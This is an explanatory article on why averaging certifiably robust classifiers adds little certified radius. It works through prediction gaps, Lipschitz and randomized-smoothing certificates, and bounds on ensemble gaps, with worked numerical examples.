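# Why ensembles of robust classifiers gain little certified radius: prediction gaps and similar Lipschitzness

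## Certified radius, prediction gap and ensembles

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, gives each of several classes a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Tiny changes to the input, often invisible to a person, can flip the prediction of an ordinary neural network. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. Certified robustness is the study of classifiers that come with a proof, for a given input, that no change within some set alters the prediction. The set is usually a ball of some radius around the input.

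An ensemble combines several classifiers, called its members, most simply by averaging their scores. Averaging tends to raise accuracy and helps with estimating uncertainty, but averaging a few classifiers that each have a decent certified radius usually doesn't produce a larger one. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras et al., 2023) works out when the average has a larger certified radius than its members. It finds that the conditions are strict, and that the possible gain shrinks as the members become more robust.

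They motivate this by analogy with accuracy, where averaging helps weak classifiers a lot and highly accurate ones hardly at all. The analogy is suggestive, but it can't be the explanation, because accuracy is capped at 100% and a radius has no obvious upper limit. The explanation has to come from the quantities that determine the radius.

### Scores, gaps and certificates

Write fᵢ(x) for the score that a classifier f gives class i at the input x. Write fA(x) for the top score and fB(x) for the score of the runner-up, the class in second place. The prediction gap is the difference between them:

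r = fA(x) − fB(x)

Every class other than the predicted one is a rival class, and the runner-up is the rival with the highest score. Many classifiers output normalised scores, which are non-negative and sum to 1, so the prediction gap cannot exceed 1. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a gap of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

A certificate at x is a set of changes δ for which x + δ provably gets the same prediction as x. When that set is a ball in some norm, its radius is the certified radius. Distances here are Euclidean. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

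The proof shows only that the prediction is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x may be provably wrong throughout a neighbourhood of x. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a useless classifier that is certified at every point because it outputs the same class with the same confidence everywhere.

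Evaluations therefore also check predictions against the true label. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best settings for each radius. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test inputs, with wrong predictions counted as zero. Zhai and colleagues observe in *MACER* (2020) that it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

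### From a gap to a radius

Whether a gap of 0.5 is large enough depends on how fast the scores can change with the input. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a differentiable score, L equals the largest gradient norm over all inputs, a standard fact reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026).

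Suppose every class score has Lipschitz constant at most L, and change the input by δ. The top score can fall by at most L‖δ‖. Any rival's score can rise by at most L‖δ‖. So the lead over any rival shrinks by at most 2L‖δ‖, and since r is the smallest of these leads, the prediction survives whenever 2L‖δ‖ is less than r. That gives the certificate:

certified radius = r / (2L)

This is the case of uniform sensitivity, where one Lipschitz bound L holds for every class. If the classes have separate constants, the radius is the smallest value, over all rivals i, of class A's lead over i divided by L_A + L_i. Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a larger radius. The Lipschitz constant of that difference, called the class-pair sensitivity, can be far below the sum of the two separate constants because the scores may rise and fall together.

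Petrov and colleagues give a small example of this with two scores over a one-dimensional input. At the input x = 2, the gap is 0.2. One score has slopes up to 1.1 and the other up to 1.3, so the uniform formula gives a certified radius of 0.2/2.6, or about 0.08. But because the slopes always differ by exactly 0.2, using the class-pair sensitivity gives a radius of 1.0, which is the true distance to the point where the prediction flips.

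(Some papers print r/(√2·L) instead. There L bounds the movement of the whole list of scores, taken as one vector, and the difference between two entries of a vector can change at most √2 times as fast as the vector moves. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use this form. The logic is the same.)

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten preserves their order, so the prediction doesn't change. The gap r and the Lipschitz constant L both become ten times larger, so the certified radius r/(2L) stays the same. A large gap alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. An unconstrained network may have a very large gap at an input, yet the gap may vanish within a tiny distance of it.

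Scale does matter once scores get added together. A weighted ensemble of N members f¹, …, fᴺ has the scores

g(x) = α₁f¹(x) + … + α_N fᴺ(x), where the weights αⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1.

If two members have scores (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), their equal-weight average is (0.55, 0.45), and the ensemble picks class 1. Multiplying the second member's scores by ten changes the average to (2.35, 3.15), so the ensemble picks class 2, even though neither member's prediction or certified radius has changed. Normalised scores prevent this, which is one reason to require them when comparing an ensemble with its members.

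### Randomized smoothing and its two radii

The r/(2L) certificate needs a provable L, which is hard to obtain for a large network. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the network with its average over noisy copies of the input. For any base classifier f, input x and noise level σ, the method makes many copies of x, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and runs f on all of them. The smoothed score of a class is the share of copies that f assigns to it or, in a softer version, the average score that f gives it. The smoothed prediction is the class with the highest smoothed score. The smoothed classifier is defined as the limit with infinitely many copies, so a finite sample only estimates it.

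Why would this yield a proof? Moving x by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old cloud and the new one mostly overlap, so an average over one can't differ much from an average over the other, whatever f does. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that for σ = 1 each smoothed score has Lipschitz constant at most √(2/π). For general σ the constant is

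L = √(2/π) / σ,

the form that appears in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023). Put into r/(2L), it gives a radius of about 0.63σr.

Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger certificate. Let pA be the smoothed score of the top class and pB that of the runner-up, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. Then the prediction is constant within

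R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Suppose there are two classes and we know only that f picks class A on a share pA of the noisy copies. Among base classifiers with that property, the one whose share of class A falls most when the noisy copies shift by δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Since f could be this worst-case classifier, nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

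For pA = 0.8, pB = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the Lipschitz constant is about 1.60, so the Lipschitz radius is 0.6/3.19, or about 0.19. The Gaussian radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 0.84), or about 0.42. The two pull further apart as the gap grows (here σ = 0.5 and pB = 1 − pA throughout):

| pA | Gap | Lipschitz radius | Gaussian radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
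| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.31 | 1.55 |

Part of the difference arises because the constant √(2/π) is larger than necessary. Its proof uses only that the base scores lie between −1 and 1. They lie between 0 and 1, and subtracting one half from every score leaves the gradients unchanged while halving the largest possible absolute value, so the constant can be halved. Salman and colleagues remark that the Lipschitz and Gaussian certificates agree for small gaps, which is true only with the halved constant. Halving it would raise the Lipschitz radius in the worked example from 0.19 to 0.38, still below the Gaussian radius of 0.42. The rest of the difference arises because the Lipschitz radius levels off as the gap approaches 1, while the Gaussian radius grows without limit.

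The Gaussian certificate is itself a Lipschitz certificate. If you replace each smoothed score p by Φ⁻¹(p), the new score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, and r/(2L) becomes exactly Cohen and colleagues' R. A nonlinear increasing transformation of the scores can therefore change the radius a great deal without changing the prediction, whereas multiplying them by a positive constant changes neither.

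In practice pA and pB are unknown. The usual procedure draws a small sample (100 noisy copies, say) to guess the top class, then a large one (100,000) to compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. Instead of estimating pB separately it uses the fact that pB can be at most 1 − pA, which turns the radius into

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The procedure abstains if the lower bound on pA is one half or less. This shortcut needs only one confidence bound, but it certifies a smaller radius when there are many classes. With pA = 0.45, pB = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the two-score formula gives a radius of about 0.18, while the shortcut gives none. The finite sample also limits the radius to about 3.8σ for 100,000 noisy copies.

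Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, small increases in pA there raise ACR sharply. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an input adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76. They also compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem. One always predicts the same class, and the other classifies every input correctly with pA = 0.9. With more than about 200 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher ACR. An ensemble that improves ACR may have improved mainly on inputs that were already easy, so certified accuracy at several radii is better evidence.

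### What certification can do today

Smoothing remains a leading method because it works with any architecture, but it requires a lot of computation. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by the standard procedure takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. They train a second network to predict the smoothed scores, which replaces up to 10,000 noisy evaluations per input with a single evaluation. Its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's.

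The alternatives also have drawbacks. Exact verification uses a constraint solver, and the problem it must solve is NP-complete for common network types. Lipschitz networks, whose layers keep L small by design, need only one evaluation per certificate, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. Even a large radius does not guarantee security. Cullen and colleagues stress that an input can receive a certificate after an attacker has already altered it.

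### Two senses of "non-robust"

Petrov and colleagues write that ensembles gain most when their members are not robust. That phrase can describe two quite different things.

An ensemble member may be an ordinary network with no useful certificate of its own. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers gives a provable bound of about 2.3 × 10¹⁰. Since a normalised gap is at most 1, the certified radius is around 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to be useful. A search for steep directions near actual inputs found a local constant of only 235, but this isn't a provable bound because the search can miss the worst direction. Training the same architecture on inputs with heavy noise (σ = 1) lowered the local estimate to 3.8. The provable bound was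 still 1.3 × 10¹¹, so the network was no easier to certify directly. Smoothing gives it a certificate anyway, because the smoothed network's Lipschitz bound, √(2/π)/σ, depends only on the noise.

A member may also have a valid certificate with a small radius because its prediction gap is small. If two networks are smoothed with σ = 0.5, and at some input one has pA = 0.55 and the other 0.99, their proven sensitivity is identical but their certified radii are 0.06 and 1.16.

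The meaning of "non-robust" depends on whether smoothing or averaging comes first. In an average of smoothed classifiers, each member is smoothed before averaging, so every member has a certificate and "non-robust" can only mean that a member has a small prediction gap. The size of the best member's gap then limits what averaging can add. In a smoothed ensemble, the members are averaged before smoothing, so they can be ordinary networks with no useful certificates of their own, and the radius depends on how their average behaves under noise.

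## How an average inherits its certificate from its members

If every member of an ensemble has a certificate, their average has one too, and you can compute it from the members' prediction gaps and sensitivities without analysing the average. To derive the formula, Petrov and colleagues first replace the Lipschitz constant with a fuller description of sensitivity, because a single number doesn't capture direction, which matters when you add classifiers together.

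### A set of gradients instead of one constant

The gradient c of a score at some input is the vector of its slopes, one per input coordinate. A small change δ to the input changes the score by about the inner product c · δ. The Lipschitz constant L depends only on the length of the longest gradient, so a score that depends on a single pixel can have the same L as one that is equally steep in every direction.

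Petrov and colleagues keep the whole set S of gradients that the score can have. Under a change δ, gradients in S can raise the score by at most

ρ_S(δ) = the largest value of c · δ over all c in S.

Mathematicians call ρ_S the support function of S. A function f is S-Lipschitz if, for every input x and every change δ,

−ρ_S(−δ) ≤ f(x + δ) − f(x) ≤ ρ_S(δ).

Any function whose gradients all lie in S has this property. Its change from x to x + δ is the accumulated slope along the straight line between them, which can't exceed ρ_S(δ). Suppose the input is one-dimensional and the slopes lie between 0.1 and 1.1. A step of +1 then raises the score by between 0.1 and 1.1. The Lipschitz constant alone, 1.1, would also allow a fall of up to 1.1.

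A certificate needs the changes that can't raise a function by more than some amount r. They form the polar set of S with radius r:

(S)ʳ = all δ with ρ_S(δ) ≤ r.

If S is the ball of all vectors of length at most L, then ρ_S(δ) = L‖δ‖ and the polar set is the ball of radius r/L, so ordinary Lipschitz reasoning is a special case. Adding gradients to S can only shrink the polar set, and raising r enlarges it.

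Suppose a classifier predicts class A at x, with a lead of rᵢ over rival i. The prediction can switch to i only if the difference fᵢ − f_A rises by at least rᵢ. Each gradient of that difference is a gradient of fᵢ minus a gradient of f_A, so it lies in Sᵢ ⊕ −S_A, the set of all such differences. Here ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of the other. This gives Theorem 1, which guarantees that the prediction at x survives every change δ that lies in the polar set of Sᵢ ⊕ −S_A with radius rᵢ for every rival i.

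When sensitivity is uniform, one set S covers all classes, and the runner-up is the only competing class that matters. The certificate is then (S ⊕ −S)ʳ, which is the familiar ball of radius r/(2L) when S is a ball.

No perturbation outside (S ⊕ −S)ʳ can be certified from S and r alone. For any such δ, there are gradients c and c′ in S with (c − c′) · δ greater than r. If the runner-up's score is linear with gradient c, the top score is linear with gradient c′, and the gap between them at x is r, then the classifier is consistent with S and r but predicts a different class at x + δ. A method that uses more information can certify more, as Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian certificate does for smoothed classifiers.

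### From the smallest certificate to the largest

Theorem 1 has some slack because Sᵢ ⊕ −S_A pairs gradients of two classes taken at different inputs. Theorem 2 removes this slack by using Dᵢ, the set of gradients of the difference fᵢ − f_A. Its certificate is the set of changes that lie in the polar set of Dᵢ with radius rᵢ for every rival i.

A certificate can be uniform (one bound for all classes), class-wise (one bound per class) or class-difference (one bound per pair of classes), and each contains the one before it. In each case you can keep the gradients themselves or only their lengths, and keeping the gradients never makes the certificate smaller.

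The one-dimensional example from the previous section separates all six. Up to x = 3, the two scores are 0.1x + 0.7 and 0.3x + 0.1. Beyond x = 3, their slopes are 1.1 and 1.3. The gap at x = 2 is 0.2.

The class-wise certificate uses the differences between each slope of the second score and each slope of the first, which are 0.2, −0.8, 1.2 and 0.2. To the right, the second score gains at most 1.2 per unit on the first, so a change of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167, is safe. To the left, it gains at most 0.8 per unit, so a change of 0.25 is safe. The certificate is [−0.25, 0.167].

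The figure 1.2 comes from subtracting a slope left of x = 3 from a slope right of it, and no single input has both. The difference at any one input is always 0.2, which is why the class-pair sensitivity gave a radius of 1.0. Moving left only puts the rival class further behind, so the class-difference certificate has no limit to the left and extends 1 to the right.

| Treatment of the classes | Using only the size of the slopes | Using the slopes themselves |
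|---|---|---|
| Uniform | [−0.077, 0.077] | [−0.167, 0.167] |
| Class-wise | [−0.083, 0.083] | [−0.25, 0.167] |
| Class-difference | [−1, 1] | everything up to 1 |

Most of the improvement in this example comes from taking the class difference, an idea older than S-Lipschitzness. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) divided each lead by the largest norm of the difference between two classes' gradients. Petrov and colleagues add the direction of the gradients and, more importantly here, a rule for combining classifiers.

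### Gaps and sensitivities average separately

The gradient of a weighted average is the weighted average of the gradients. If two members have class-difference gradient sets Dᵢ¹ and Dᵢ², every gradient of the average's class difference therefore lies in α₁Dᵢ¹ ⊕ α₂Dᵢ². Theorem 3 puts this set into Theorem 2. The ensemble keeps its prediction A under every change δ that lies, for each rival i, in the polar set of

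α₁Dᵢ¹ ⊕ α₂Dᵢ²

with radius rᵢ, where rᵢ is now the lead of A over i in the ensemble's own scores. Further members just add further terms.

The formula is much simpler when each member j has uniform sensitivity with Lipschitz constant Lⱼ, and all members agree on the top class and the runner-up. Write rⱼ for member j's gap. The ensemble's certified radius is

R = (α₁r₁ + α₂r₂) / (2(α₁L₁ + α₂L₂)).

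An ensemble's certified radius is its members' average gap divided by twice their average sensitivity. Petrov and colleagues give an example in which the first member has gap 1 and sensitivity 0.5, and the second has gap 0.75 and sensitivity 0.2. Their radii are 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 and 0.75/(2 × 0.2) = 1.875. With equal weights, the ensemble has gap 0.875 and sensitivity 0.35, so its radius is 0.875/(2 × 0.35) = 1.25.

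The ensemble's radius is below 1.44, the midpoint of the two members' radii. Since rⱼ = 2LⱼRⱼ, the ensemble's radius is a weighted mean of the members' radii in which member j has weight αⱼLⱼ, so a more sensitive member counts for more. The first member has 5/7 of the weight in this mean even though it has only half the vote. Giving the second member 75% of the vote raises the radius to 1.48, and giving it 90% raises it to 1.68. Reaching the second member's own radius of 1.875 requires dropping the first member.

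This distortion disappears if the members have the same sensitivity, as classifiers smoothed with the same noise level do under the Lipschitz bound. The ensemble's radius is then the ordinary weighted mean of the members' radii, so it still cannot exceed the largest of them.

*The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from Lipschitz constants alone. For maximum robustness, it recommends giving the network with the smallest constant a weight of 1 and the others 0. This rule can fail badly because it leaves out the prediction gaps. If the second member above had a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.75, its radius would be 0.25, but the rule would still choose it over the first member, whose radius is 1.

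### When the average must land in between

For two members with certificates Q₁ and Q₂, Petrov and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for the ensemble's certificate Q:

- Q is larger than the union of Q₁ and Q₂. The ensemble certifies every change that either member certifies, and more.
- Q lies in between. It contains the intersection of Q₁ and Q₂ and fits inside their union.
- Q is smaller than the intersection. The ensemble fails to certify some changes that both members certify.

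For balls in the same norm, this just means a radius above the best member's, between the two, or below the worst member's. (Sets of irregular shape can also overlap in ways that fit none of the three.)

Theorem 4 covers what is probably the most common case. Suppose all members agree on the top class A and the runner-up B, and each member's sensitivity is uniform across classes, though it may differ between members. Then the ensemble's certificate lies between the smallest and largest of its members' certificates, whatever the weights.

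The proof is short. Let hⱼ(δ) be the most that a change δ can reduce any lead in member j, given that member's gradient set. (It is the support function of Sʲ ⊕ −Sʲ.) Member j's certificate is then all δ with hⱼ(δ) ≤ rⱼ. Because every member ranks A first and B second, the average does too, and its gap is α₁r₁ + α₂r₂. Its certificate is therefore all δ with

α₁h₁(δ) + α₂h₂(δ) ≤ α₁r₁ + α₂r₂.

If both members certify a change δ, then h₁(δ) ≤ r₁ and h₂(δ) ≤ r₂. Adding these inequalities with their weights gives the ensemble's inequality, so the ensemble's certificate contains the intersection of its members' certificates. If neither member certifies δ, then h₁(δ) > r₁ and h₂(δ) > r₂, so the weighted sum exceeds the ensemble's bound and the ensemble doesn't certify δ either. Its certificate therefore lies inside the union of its members' certificates. The same argument works for any number of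 members.

This result needs both assumptions. If members have different runners-up, their average can have a larger gap than any of them. The rival class that limits the certified radius can also differ between members when sensitivities vary across class pairs.

Theorem 4 compares sets, and a set can fit inside the union of two others while containing a larger ball than either. Suppose there are two classes and two input coordinates, and each member's lead depends on only one coordinate, the first member's on the first and the second member's on the second. Each lead is linear with slope 1 and each gap is 1. The first member's uniform certificate is an infinite strip in which the first coordinate changes by at most 1 and the second by any amount. The second member's is the same strip turned by 90 degrees, and the largest ball in either strip has radius 1. The equal-weight average certifies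 every change with |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ 2. These changes form a diamond that contains the square where the strips cross and fits inside the strips' union. The largest ball in the diamond has radius √2, or about 1.41.

Petrov and colleagues mention such directionally balanced certificates as a case where it is desirable for the ensemble's certificate to fall between those of its members. Getting the gain requires knowing the directions in which each member is sensitive. The scalar formula gives 1 in this example. The Lipschitz bound for randomized smoothing is the same in every direction, so it can't reveal such a gain.

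The theorem also applies to one input at a time. If two equally sensitive members have radii of 2 and 0.5 at one input and 0.5 and 2 at another, their equal-weight average has radius 1.25 at both. At a required radius of 1, each member certifies one input and the ensemble certifies both. Assuming correct predictions, certified accuracy doubles even though the ensemble does not beat its best member at either input. The average certified radius stays at 1.25. Petrov and colleagues also point out that an ensemble can be more robust overall than any single member even if, at every input, some member is more robust than the ensemble.

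This result covers S-Lipschitz certificates. Under the Gaussian certificate, an average can have a smaller radius than any of its members. Take two classifiers smoothed with σ = 0.5 that agree on the top two of many classes. One has pA = 0.5 and pB = 0.01, and the other has pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.09. Cohen and colleagues' two-score formula gives them radii of 0.58 and 0.66. Their average has pA = 0.7 and pB = 0.05, and its radius is only 0.54. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 0, so raising pB from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the radius sharply. The usual shortcut σΦ⁻¹(pA) avoids the problem. It depends only on pA and increases with it, so the average's radius always falls between the members' radii.

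### What the members' bounds leave out

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may be conservative. They infer the ensemble's certificate from bounds on its members, and analysing the combined network directly could certify a larger radius.

A small example shows how much can be lost. Two members classify a one-dimensional input into two classes, and both have a lead of 0.8 at x. The first member's lead is 0.8 everywhere except in a dip to the right of x. The dip begins at a distance of 0.5 from x, falls with slope 2 to a lead of −0.2 at a distance of 1, and then rises back to 0.8 at the same rate. The second member has the same dip on the left. Each member's prediction therefore flips at a distance of 0.9. The average's prediction never flips, because one member's lead is always 0.8 where the other's dips, so the average lead never falls below (−0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.3.

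Theorem 3 gives the average a radius of only 0.8/2 = 0.4, the same as each member, because the separate bounds don't rule out both members falling at once. Only one member moves at a time, and it has half the weight, so measuring the average's slope directly would give 1 and a radius of 0.8. That is double what either member can certify, even though the members agree on both classes and have uniform sensitivity. Theorem 4 therefore limits what the average inherits, but the average's actual robustness can be greater. The same example contradicts the claim in *The robust way to stack and bag* that an ensemble's Lipschitz constant can at best equal the smallest among its members. It is true of the weighted average of the members' bounds, but the ensemble's actual constant can be lower.

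Another loss comes from using bounds that hold over the whole input space. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and steep only at the transitions between classes. A global bound reflects only the steep parts. They instead bounded the slopes within a ball around each input, which gave bounds up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. Petrov and colleagues' theorems also work with local bounds, but the resulting certificate can't extend outside the region where the local bound holds.

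Even the exact Lipschitz constant can leave robust inputs uncertified. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, studies networks made of linear pieces, which include ReLU networks. Around a sharp corner of the decision boundary, the inputs at distance ε from the boundary form a curved surface, but the region that a Lipschitz method certifies has flat edges. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular boundaries meet, and a cube of side ε next to it. A Lipschitz method certifies nothing in the cube at radius ε, although only the points within ε of the corner are non-robust. By Leino's formula, these points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten.

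Leino also proves that suitable scores can make Lipschitz certificates exact for any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce. Brau and colleagues describe one way to do this for two classes, which is to make the lead equal to the distance from the boundary. Averaging can destroy this property. Both members in the two-coordinate example have it, but their average has a lead of 1 at an input that is 1.41 from its boundary.

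An exact verifier avoids all of these losses. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) describes how to apply one to an ensemble by joining the members into a single large network, with a shared input layer and a final layer that averages their outputs. A standard verifier can then search this network for a change to the input that flips the prediction, or prove that none exists. But combining k members makes the network about k times larger, and verification becomes exponentially harder as the network grows.

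Amir and colleagues therefore checked members in pairs. Using ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, they chose 200 images that all ten classified correctly and checked whether some small change to an image would make both networks in a pair wrong at once. They paired one member of a five-network ensemble with each of its four partners, which gave 800 cases. The verifier found a shared failure in 74 of them when each pixel could change by up to 0.02, and in 694 when the limit was 0.06. A shared failure doesn't prove that the average fails, since the two networks may pick different wrong classes. But networks trained in the same way seem to share many weak spots, which leaves less room for the cancellation in the example of the two dips.

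Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, ran an exact verifier on a very small averaging ensemble. They trained a two-layer network to be robust on even digits and a three-layer network to be robust on odd digits. For 100 test images, they computed the smallest change that flips each prediction, measured as the sum of absolute pixel changes. At every distance, the verifier certified more images for the average than for either member.

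This shows that averaging can help, but not that the average beat the better member on individual images. Each member specialised in half of the digits, so an average whose certified radius fell between theirs on every image could still have certified more images in total. Both members were also weak, keeping a correct prediction on only 23% and 28% of images when each pixel could change by 0.02. Jonas and Evans found that the verifier scaled poorly to deeper and convolutional networks, and that robust networks were harder to verify than non-robust ones. Exact verification is therefore least practical for ensembles of robust members, where it would be the most useful check on the theory.

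## How large prediction gaps limit the gain

Suppose one Lipschitz bound L holds for every class of every member, as it does for members smoothed with the same σ. The bound then holds for their average too, so every certified radius, including the ensemble's, is a prediction gap divided by 2L. Whatever averaging adds to the radius at an input is therefore what it adds to the gap, divided by 2L.

If L is fixed, the analogy with accuracy partly holds, because a normalised gap is at most 1 and so no radius can exceed 1/(2L). For randomized smoothing this maximum is about 0.63σ, and a member with a gap of 0.9 already reaches 90% of it. Averaging also can't raise an ensemble's gap from 0.2 to 1, although the maximum alone would allow it.

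### At most half of the way to 1

Let K be the number of classes and r the largest gap that any member has at some input. Proposition 3 of Petrov and colleagues says that, for any number of members and any weights, the ensemble's gap is at most

r + (1 − r)(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

The second term is the largest possible gain over the best member. The proof assumes only that each member's scores are non-negative and sum to 1.

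In each member, the top score and the runner-up's score add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r. Adding these two inequalities shows that the top score is at most (1 + r)/2. No member gives any class a higher score than that, so each class's average score is also at most (1 + r)/2.

Now call the ensemble's top score t. The other K − 1 classes share the remaining 1 − t, and the largest of them gets at least an equal share, (1 − t)/(K − 1). The ensemble's gap is therefore at most t − (1 − t)/(K − 1). This expression grows with t, so its largest value is at t = (1 + r)/2, where it equals

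(1 + r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

Rearranging gives the bound above.

The proof also shows that averaging cannot raise the top score above that of the most confident member, but it can widen the gap by spreading the runner-up's score over several classes. If a member with prediction gap r divides its entire score between two classes, the runner-up has (1 − r)/2. Removing that score entirely would add (1 − r)/2 to the gap, which is half the distance from r to 1.

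Some ensembles reach the bound. In one example, K − 1 equally weighted members all give the same class the score (1 + r)/2, and each gives the remaining (1 − r)/2 to a different rival. The average keeps the top score and divides the remainder evenly among all K − 1 rivals, which is the worst case for the runner-up in the proof.

If two ensemble members score three classes as (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), they agree on the top class but completely disagree about the runner-up. Each has a prediction gap of 0.2, and their average, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), has a gap of 0.4, which doubles the certified radius. If their scores are instead (0.95, 0.05, 0) and (0.95, 0, 0.05), the average is (0.95, 0.025, 0.025), and the gap rises only from 0.9 to 0.925. The members still completely disagree about the runner-up, but the radius grows by less than 3% because each gives only 0.05 to the classes below the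 top one.

The largest possible ensemble gap for other cases is as follows:

| Best member's gap r | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

With two classes there is never any gain, because averaging cannot spread the runner-up's score over other classes. With a thousand classes, the ensemble's gap can be triple the best member's if the best member's gap is 0.2, but only about 6% larger if it is 0.9.

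This argument depends on normalised scores. Members with the scores (0, −1, −101) and (0, −101, −1) each have a gap of 1, but their average has a gap of 51. Adding a constant to a score doesn't change its slopes, so both members could have these scores with any Lipschitz constant. Proposition 3 therefore sets no limit without normalisation, which matters for networks that certify their raw outputs.

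### Fewer members, smaller gain

With 1,000 classes, the construction that reaches the bound needs 999 members. Ensembles of robust classifiers usually have only a few, and a small change to the proof shows how much an ensemble of that size can gain.

Suppose N members agree on the top class A. Let aⱼ be member j's score for A and bⱼ its score for its own runner-up, so that bⱼ ≥ aⱼ − r. Let m be the number of different classes that appear as somebody's runner-up. In the ensemble, these m classes together have at least the weighted average of the bⱼ. If t is the ensemble's score for A, that average is at least t − r. One of the m classes must have at least an equal share of it, so the ensemble's runner-up has at least (t − r)/m. The gap is then at most t − (t − r)/m, and putting in t = (1 + r)/2 again gives

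r + (1 − r)(m − 1) / (2m).

This is Proposition 3 with m in place of K − 1. Since m can't exceed the number of members, N, or the number of rivals, K − 1, the bound uses the smaller of the two.

Two members can therefore close at most a quarter of the distance from r to 1, however many classes there are. Three can close at most a third, and six at most five twelfths. At r = 0.9, a two-member ensemble can't exceed 0.925, even on ImageNet, where the upper bound in the table is 0.950.

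If all members share one runner-up, m is 1 and the gain is zero, as Theorem 4 already implied. (Agreement on the top class turns out not to be necessary for the bound. If a member prefers another class to the ensemble's choice A, let bⱼ be that member's highest score for any class other than A. It is at least aⱼ, so the inequality bⱼ ≥ aⱼ − r still holds and the rest of the argument goes through.)

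### Random ensembles stay far below the bound

Petrov and colleagues checked how close arbitrary ensembles come to the limit. They generated 1,000 ensembles of two, three or four members, drawing each member's scores uniformly at random from all normalised scores over four classes. For each ensemble, they searched for the weights that give the largest gap, then tried equal weights.

Even with the best weights for each input, most ensembles stayed far below the bound. This test favors the ensembles, because a deployed ensemble normally uses the same weights for all inputs. With equal weights, only a few ensembles had a larger gap than their best member. In 43.2% of cases, the ensemble had a smaller gap than its worst member, which can only happen when members disagree on the top class.

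An ensemble rarely has a larger prediction gap than its best member. Suppose the best member predicts class A with runner-up B and gap r₁. The ensemble's lead of A over B is a weighted average of the members' leads, so it can exceed r₁ only if another member scores A above B by more than r₁. When r₁ is large, that member must be nearly as confident in A as the best member. For example, members with scores (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) agree on the top class and have different runner-ups, but the second scores A only 0.6 above B, which is less than the first member's gap of 0.8. Equal weights give a gap of 0.55, and no weights give more than 0.8.

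That kind of help is unlikely in the simulation, because each member's top class is drawn at random from four. Two members agree one time in four, and four members all agree one time in 64. Members trained on the same data agree far more often, so the 43.2% shouldn't be read as a forecast for real networks.

The random members also mostly have small prediction gaps. Uniform draws over four classes have an average gap of 0.25, and fewer than 1% of them have a gap above 0.8, so the simulation provides little direct evidence about highly robust members. It mainly covers the range where Proposition 3 allows the largest gains, and the random ensembles seldom achieved them. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the bound for four classes allows a gain of (1 − r)/3 and a two-member ensemble can gain at most (1 − r)/4.

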